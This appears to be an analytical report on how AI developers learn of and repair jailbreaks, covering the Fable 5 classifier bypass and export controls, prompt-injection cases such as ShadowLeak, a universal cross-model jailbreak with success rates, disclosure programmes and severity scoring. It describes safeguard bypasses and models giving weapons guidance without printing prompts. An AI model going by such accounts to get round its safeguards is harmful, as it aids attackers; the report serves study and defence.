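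#### The government's concern

The administration reasoned that if American researchers could jailbreak Fable 5, foreign adversaries could too, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. Politico's *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* reports that, according to a White House official, the National Security Agency had looked at Amazon's findings and officials felt they had "proof".

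The concern had some basis. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Only the safeguards kept the public from using those abilities, and somebody had found a gap in them within days. An official who couldn't judge how serious the gap was might reasonably prefer to cut off access first and investigate afterwards.

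However, the order gave no details of the threat, and Anthropic says the government had offered only verbal evidence. The controls also left out other companies' models with similar abilities. Senator Mark Warner, quoted in a later version of CyberScoop's report, questioned whether objective security concerns had driven the decision, given the administration's open hostility towards Anthropic.

#### Anthropic's case

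Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued to officials that the bypass was narrow, according to Fortune (2026). The company later supported this with tests in which weaker models found the same flaws that Fable 5 had found. All eight other models it tested, including the small and much older Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic also warned that if governments recalled models over a single narrow jailbreak, no leading developer could release a new model.

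These tests are strong evidence that Amazon's results did not give attackers any new ability. They are weaker evidence about what the technique could have done on other code. Weak models can find easy flaws, so a weak model and a strong one may get the same results on easy code. An attacker would try the technique on code whose flaws only a model like Mythos 5 could find. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but it doesn't report a test on such code.

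#### What outside experts thought

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's paper at Anthropic's request. Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* argues that Amazon hadn't found a bypass. Programmers who defend software have to find flaws, fix them and test the fixes, and Moussouris considers doing this work for them the most valuable use of an AI model. She concluded that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without making the model worse at defence.

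Willison (2026), a programmer, agreed that coding models are meant to fix bugs, and that security flaws are the most important ones. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They wrote that models of this class were good, but not uniquely good, at finding and exploiting flaws, and that taking the best tools away from defenders was dangerous while Chinese models were improving quickly.

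The number of signatories is weaker evidence about the flaw itself. Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the paper, so the others were judging the policy, not Amazon's results. Their argument also has a weakness, as Kahn points out, because an attacker could use the same process to find flaws in other people's code. A model can't easily distinguish an owner who wants to repair software from an attacker who wants to break into it.

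#### The repair and its cost

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with the retrained classifier. The classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and Anthropic adds that the few answers that still get through may lack the detail an attacker would need. Researchers at the US Department of Commerce, which had imposed the controls, tested the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, they agreed that both were extremely strong.

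The 19 days from suspension to return included more than the repair, because Anthropic and the government also reviewed the evidence, tested the safeguards and negotiated over access. Anthropic hasn't published when the classifier was ready, so the repair could have taken a few days or most of the 19. Its start date is also uncertain, because Anthropic may have known of the flaw before 12 June.

The public could use the technique on Fable 5 for at most about three days, from release to suspension. By that measure the flaw's lifetime was very short, but it ended because the model was withdrawn. The patch only allowed the model to come back.

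The classifier that closed the gap was bound to block more ordinary coding requests too, because the technique had worked only on a margin of probably harmless requests that Anthropic deliberately blocks. Blocked requests go to the weaker Opus 4.8, so users still get an answer, but perhaps a worse one.

Moussouris saw this as confirmation of her warning. Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* argues that routine coding and debugging are the daily work of defence, and that most organisations will never qualify for access to Mythos 5. She was wrong if "fixed" means that the reported technique stops working, but she seems to have been right that Anthropic couldn't block it without also blocking useful work. It is hard to judge how much defenders lost, because Anthropic hasn't published the increase in blocked requests.

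### Comparing the repairs

| | Bing | ShadowLeak | ZombieAgent | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who found the flaw | Early users, February 2023 | Radware, by 18 June 2025 | Radware, by 26 September 2025 | Amazon, by 11 June 2026 |
| When the developer knew | By 17 February | 19 June | 30 September | By 12 June, exact date unknown |
| When users were protected | 17 February | Early August | 16 December | 12 June by withdrawal, 1 July by a patch |
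| Cost to users | No long conversations at first | None reported | None reported, though the broader link rule brings warnings | 19 days without the model, then more blocked requests |
| Did a variant follow? | None widely reported | Yes, ZombieAgent | A harder version remains possible | None widely reported |

The fastest measures were also the least precise. Microsoft cut off long conversations and Anthropic withdrew a whole model, and both changes took effect within hours of the decision. OpenAI's more precise repairs took weeks or months. OpenAI could perhaps have disconnected email from Deep Research on 19 June until the repair was ready, but Radware's timeline lists no such step. That would have protected everyone at once, but it would also have removed a feature that many users had chosen to switch on.

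A developer may find it easier to accept such a drawback when the problem is public. Bing's answers were in the news, and a government ordered Anthropic to act. Radware kept both flaws it found secret until OpenAI had fixed them, so OpenAI was under less pressure from the press and its customers. Secrecy also made attackers less likely to learn of the flaws before they were fixed. There are too few cases to separate the effect of publicity from differences between the companies and the flaws.

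Three incidents are also far too few to estimate how often a patch fails. A variant is known to have followed one of them. Even if they were a random sample, that result would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%. They are not a random sample, because people remember these incidents for what went visibly wrong, while a developer that quietly fixes a jailbreak in an afternoon has little reason to publish the dates. Typical repairs may therefore be much faster.

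The opposite error is also possible, because each of these flaws came to light when users posted about it or researchers reported it. A flaw that an attacker found and kept secret would not appear in such a comparison, however long it lasted. Even for the known flaws, the public records don't establish who found them first. If somebody else was using ShadowLeak before Radware reported it, the evidence would probably be in OpenAI's logs.

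## What delays or limits a central fix

A developer can change a hosted model for everyone at once, but first it has to learn of the flaw, judge how serious it is and accept the drawbacks of the fix for users. Any of these steps can take longer than building the fix. Only OpenAI could search its logs for earlier uses of the ShadowLeak attack, and only while it kept those logs.

### Detection and stored conversations

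Some misuse is hard to see in a single conversation. Suppose someone asks a chatbot on Monday how a certain lock works, on Tuesday when museum guards usually change shifts, and on Wednesday how to sell a painting without papers. Each question could be innocent, but together they suggest a planned burglary. OpenAI therefore runs automated systems that look for unsafe patterns across conversations, in addition to checking individual answers and reviewing accounts. A developer can only look for such patterns in stored conversations.

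Many of Anthropic's business customers had terms under which the company stored nothing. When it released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, Anthropic replaced these terms with 30-day retention for that model. Anthropic says the change affected only these customers, including those that reached the model through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds. Its consumer plans did not change, because it already stored those conversations.

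Stored conversations help most after somebody reports a jailbreak. The developer can search them for other people who used the same technique and train a classifier on what it finds. But a 30-day retention period is short compared with how long some flaws may stay hidden. If a report arrives 60 days after an attacker first used a jailbreak, the developer has deleted the conversations from the first 30 days, so it can't tell when the misuse began or how much harm it did.

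Retention can also be a problem for customers. A hospital or law firm may have promised its own clients that no outside company will keep their information. Anthropic acknowledged that the policy "carries real costs for us with customers". According to *Data retention*, part of the manual for Amazon's cloud service, AWS, customers who want to use certain models must change the default setting to one that instructs Amazon to keep their data and share it with the model's developer.

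Anthropic softened the rule within three months. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that new safeguards for businesses, introduced with Fable 5.1 on 1 September, are meant to match the privacy of zero retention while still letting Anthropic act against malicious use. The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models* says that customers keep the data in their own cloud storage and set their own retention policies, and that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy the month before. According to TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic*, automated monitoring still runs on the data, but the customer's own staff do any human review. Anthropic's *Covered Models* also describes a temporary zero-retention option for eligible customers.

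A customer's own staff can often tell whether a strange request was part of somebody's job, which an outsider can't, but they see only their own company's conversations. If an attacker tries the same technique from accounts at five companies, each reviewer may see one odd conversation and dismiss it. Anthropic may also get fewer examples to train on. How much detection the new arrangement loses depends on what the automated monitoring passes back to Anthropic.

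### Reporting a jailbreak

Monitoring misses some jailbreaks, so developers also depend on outsiders to report them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, argue that outsiders often have no good way to do so. Rich Barton-Cooper works at MATS, a research non-profit, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, the organisation behind the AI Security Leaderboard. They describe these channels as of August 2026:

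| Developer | How an outsider could report a jailbreak | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reward programme for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | The company must accept the researcher, who signs a secrecy agreement |
| Anthropic | Similar programme for the same weapons | The same |
| Anthropic | Open programme for hacking jailbreaks of Fable 5 | No payment and no secrecy agreement; researchers agree the timing of publication with Anthropic |
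| Google | Feedback button, or a form for unlawful content | No way to describe the technique and no guarantee of action |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | Email address | None stated |
| Meta | None named, and its security programme excludes jailbreaks | None |

Anthropic opened its hacking programme only after the government had forced Fable 5 offline. Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that outside pressure, more than the severity of the risk, explains why there is an open channel for hacking but not for weapons of mass destruction. That seems plausible, but a company might also want more control over who handles jailbreaks for biological weapons, because a leaked one could do irreversible harm.

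Google has said that disclosure programmes aren't the right solution for jailbreaks, because fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Experiments by Peng and colleagues support this for known families of jailbreaks. Google has a point about the underlying weakness, since attackers who adapt usually get past such patches. But this is a poor reason not to accept reports, because a developer can block the reported technique while it works on something better.

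#### One jailbreak and many developers

Barton-Cooper had tried to use these channels. In September 2025 a research tool Barton-Cooper had built for another purpose turned out to be easy to convert into a universal jailbreak. Getting the jailbreak to work on one model took two to three hours, and confirming that it worked on three of the four leading models tried took about three days. In October Barton-Cooper emailed xAI screenshots of harmful answers, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. xAI sent only an automatic reply.

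According to Barton-Cooper's later account, *From safety research prompt to cross model universal*, some developers fixed the flaw, while others kept releasing new models that still had it. Barton-Cooper tested the jailbreak with 179 requests about weapons and hacking on 23 models from seven companies, not including OpenAI. The table shows how often the jailbreak fully succeeded on some older and newer models from the same company, with extended reasoning off or at its lowest setting.

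| Developer | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 100% | Claude Sonnet 5: 0% |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick: 99.4% | Muse Spark 1.1: 0.6% |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.5: 99.4% | Kimi K3: 20.1% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 95.5% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 34.1% |
| DeepSeek | V3.2: 98.3% | V4 Pro: 99.4% |

Nearly a year after Barton-Cooper began reporting the jailbreak, it still worked at least a fifth of the time on newer models from three of these five companies, as scored by an automated judge. These figures don't show which companies acted on a report, because general safety training may also make a new model resist an old prompt.

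xAI didn't answer the email, but it apparently added safeguards to Grok 4 when the model was already in use. Grok 4 was among the easiest models to jailbreak when Barton-Cooper first tried it in autumn 2025. In the later test, the technique worked on it only 11.2% of the time, and Grok 4.5 gave one partly complete harmful answer. xAI may have acted on the email, but it hasn't confirmed this. A researcher who gets no reply can't tell whether the developer ignored the report or quietly fixed the flaw, and so doesn't know whether to keep pressing or when it is safe to publish.

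Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may explain some of the silence. If a company records that it knew of a danger, a victim's lawyers may later use that record to show negligence. Researchers also face legal risks, because looking for harmful answers breaks the developers' terms of use, and promises not to sue security researchers may not cover jailbreaks.

#### Secrecy agreements

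The reward programmes for weapons-related jailbreaks have good reason to require secrecy, since attackers could use any working jailbreak published before it is fixed. But the agreements last long after the fix. Anthropic's forbids participants to disclose even resolved jailbreaks without its consent, and OpenAI's covers all prompts, answers and findings. It is also unclear whether someone who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may warn the other companies.

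Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep the harmful answers and full prompts secret, but let researchers describe their work in general terms once the developer has fixed the flaw or a deadline has passed. Researchers could also inform governments and other affected companies at any time. These disclosures would help attackers little, because attackers need the prompt, and they would give developers a reason to fix flaws quickly.

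Strict terms may also drive away the people whom developers most need to hear from. When OpenAI announced a reward programme for biological jailbreaks of GPT-5.5, users of the forum Hacker News complained that participants would be silenced and could not appeal if OpenAI rejected their work. One wrote that the subject interested them but that signing such an agreement was "a lot to ask". A handful of comments is too little evidence to tell how many skilled people stay away, but those who do can post their findings on social media, sell them or keep them to themselves.

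Pliny the Liberator said in July 2026 that one universal technique was being withheld from the public. It is unclear whether any developer has since received or blocked it. If it still works, it is the kind of hidden flaw that contributes most to the average in the race model.

Even if Pliny never releases the technique, somebody else may find it. Pliny has already published a jailbreak of GPT-5.2 that relied on much the same approach as a slightly older one by Barton-Cooper, and the two had the idea independently. One case is weak evidence of how often this happens, but it is a reason to treat a withheld technique as urgent. A developer that learns only the general idea could still search for variants and train against them.

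### Judging severity

A developer that receives hundreds of reports has to decide which to fix first. Each company currently grades the severity of jailbreaks itself, often by rules it doesn't publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that a company has an interest in grading them as less severe, because it likes to advertise that its model withstood outside testing. Gleave's organisation tests models for several developers before release, and has found that developers listen but dispute the severity of its findings and decide alone when to update their safeguards.

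Anthropic has published a draft scale for hacking jailbreaks, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity or CJS, on which it worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores each jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | What gives a low score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Other available tools or models can do the same |
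| Breadth | How many different targets or kinds of attack it works on | It works on a single software flaw |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | It took months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret |

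The four scores add up to one of five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak with zero capability gain is CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. Anthropic may later raise the level but not lower it. For example, it might raise the level if the jailbreak exploits a basic ability of the model that will take a long time to patch, or if it becomes more dangerous in combination with another unpatched flaw.

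Anthropic illustrates the first axis with Log4Shell, a severe flaw, made public in December 2021, in a widely used piece of software. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell that month, when no other tool could, would have produced a large capability gain, because it would have given attackers a way into a huge number of systems. The same jailbreak would produce no gain today, because every security scanner already detects the flaw. The jailbreak would therefore have been far more serious in 2021, even though the model does the same thing in both cases.

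This makes sense for deciding what to fix first, because a developer gains little by withholding something that attackers can get elsewhere. But a jailbreak's score also falls whenever rival models catch up, even though attackers have become no less dangerous. If open-weight models reach a certain hacking ability six months after the best closed ones, a jailbreak rated critical in January could be rated informational by July. Falling scores would then be poor evidence that safeguards were working.

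A jailbreak's score on the scale also depends on which models the developer compares its own with. The jailbreak that led to the suspension of Fable 5 would probably score zero if judged against the weaker models in Anthropic's own tests. An official who suspected that the technique would also work on harder code would score it higher, and settling that disagreement would take more tests.

Discoverability is hard to score because the developer knows whether the person who reported a jailbreak has kept it secret, but not whether an attacker found it first. A low score may therefore be wrong in the cases that matter most. The scale also gives higher scores to techniques that work for more kinds of attack, but it has no axis for how many companies' models a technique works on. Barton-Cooper's technique was so hard to deal with because it worked on models from many companies.

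A shared scale would still be better than private ones, because outsiders could at least check a company's reasoning. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support it and would like similar scales for other dangers, with an independent expert to hear appeals. Anthropic promises to start adding preliminary protections against the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cripple power grids, as soon as it confirms their severity. It is also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. But the promise sets no deadline for confirming severity or for responding to less severe jailbreaks.

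### The price of a wider filter

Once a developer decides to act, the quickest lasting fix is often to make a classifier block more requests. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls its safety margin. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Anthropic divides requests about computer security into four groups. Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block clearly harmful work, such as writing ransomware, and work that both attackers and professionals do, such as breaking into a network to test it. They are meant to allow everyday tasks such as debugging. The remaining group, between these, is tasks that mostly help defenders, such as finding flaws that other tools can already find. Anthropic isn't very worried about this group but still blocks a large fraction of it, and the classifiers also block some everyday tasks.

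An invented example shows how the margin works. Suppose a classifier gives every request a danger score from 0 to 100 and blocks anything above 60. An attacker finds a disguise that lowers a request's score by 15 points. A mildly suspicious request that scored 70 now gets through at 55, but a dangerous one that scored 90 is still blocked at 75, so the jailbreak is of little use to the attacker. If the developer lowers the limit to 40, the classifier blocks both disguised requests.

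The lower limit affects far more harmless requests than harmful ones, because nearly all requests are harmless. Suppose that a million harmless requests and 100 harmful ones arrive each day, and that the classifier performs as follows:

| Blocks scores above | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked | Extra harmless requests blocked for each extra harmful one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 90 | 500 | 6 |
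| 60 | 97 | 3,000 | 357 |
| 40 | 99 | 15,000 | 6,000 |

The first restriction a filter imposes stops most attacks and inconveniences few users. Each later restriction stops fewer additional attacks and inconveniences many more users, because the remaining harmful requests look increasingly like ordinary ones. A developer that widens the filter after every jailbreak report will therefore disrupt more ordinary use with each fix. It can avoid this only by making the classifier better at telling harmful requests from ordinary ones.

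Few developers publish how often they block harmless requests, and the published rates are hard to compare. GPT-6 Astra's rate of 4.7% in SecureBio's biology test is far above the rates for Constitutional Classifiers, partly because all of SecureBio's requests concerned a sensitive subject, while most ordinary requests don't.

A low average block rate can hide a heavy burden on a small group. If 1% of requests concern computer security and a classifier blocks one in twenty of those and nothing else, the overall rate is 0.05%. But a security engineer who makes 40 such requests a day would be blocked about twice daily. Without a published rate for Fable 5, Anthropic's customers can't tell how large this burden is. A rate for each profession or subject would be more useful to them than a single average.

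OpenAI has made a similar choice with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose safeguards it says block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful hacking activity as those of earlier models. That count probably includes many requests from people who meant no harm. OpenAI acknowledges the inconvenience and lets users retry a blocked request on a less capable model. It says it is starting cautiously and loosening the safeguards as it learns from real use, much as Microsoft did with Bing's chat limits.

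A central fix also takes staff time. In the month before it launched Fable 5, Anthropic moved people from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards. A company under commercial pressure may not be willing to do that for every model, and a smaller one may not be able to.

### Sharing between developers

When a jailbreak works on several companies' models, a fix by one company leaves the others' models exposed. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has arranged an agreement that lets its members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, share information about such flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask the members to use the agreement heavily and to publish how much they use it, since outsiders currently can't tell.

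AI companies can also learn of jailbreaks in each other's models through governments. Anthropic has promised to tell the US government about significant jailbreaks and to give officials its new safeguards to test. It will also take part in a federal clearing house for software vulnerabilities, set up by a presidential order of 2 June 2026. But these promises cover only one company and one government, and a rival learns of a jailbreak this way only if an official passes the warning on.

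Since 1988, Carnegie Mellon University's CERT Coordination Center has served as a neutral go-between for flaws in ordinary software. It receives reports, tells every affected company, and publishes a notice after those companies have had time to prepare a fix. In July 2026, researchers from six American universities, including MIT and Stanford, released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports about AI models into the same process.

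Barton-Cooper and Gleave want to go further and create a clearing house for AI. It would vet the people who submit jailbreaks, grade every report by one standard, and tell all affected developers and the relevant governments at the same time. After a limited period of secrecy, it would help researchers publish and pay them from a fund financed by developers. It would also publish how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were, and how long the developer took to fix them.

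Such a body would have saved Barton-Cooper months of writing to individual companies. Its large collection of working jailbreaks would also attract thieves. The bigger doubt is whether developers would respond to it. CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) records an early attempt. One jailbreak, Inception, worked on eight companies' services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The center informed most of the companies on 6 March 2025 and published its notice 50 days later. Of the seven developers whose responses the notice lists, only DeepSeek had sent a statement, which called the flaw a traditional jailbreak and promised further improvements.

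The same notice says that various companies had supplied statements and changed their services to stop the jailbreaks. This is hard to reconcile with the notice's own list, and the notice doesn't specify which companies made changes or when. A go-between can warn everyone at once, but it can't make them reply.

### Unpublished repair times

Nobody outside the companies can say how long a typical jailbreak repair takes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote in August 2026 that developers' speed of response was opaque to policymakers and the public. Most public dates come from researchers, such as those at Radware, who kept their own records.

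Even a date wouldn't prove that a repair had worked. In *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side* (2026), David Kuszmar, who reported Inception, describes several jailbreaks that affected nearly all the major models. Claude was vulnerable to two of them, and Anthropic marked both as resolved. But according to iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news report from 5 December, Kuszmar recently tried Inception on Claude again and found that the same prompts still worked. He also says that Anthropic didn't answer messages about it.

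This is one researcher's claim, reported second-hand and without a reply from Anthropic. The company may regard the answers as harmless, or the jailbreak may have stopped working for a time and then started working again on a newer model. If the claim is right, a technique that Anthropic first heard of in March 2025 was usable more than a year and a half later. A developer that published its repair times would need to retest old jailbreaks on every new model and count a flaw as open again whenever one of them worked.
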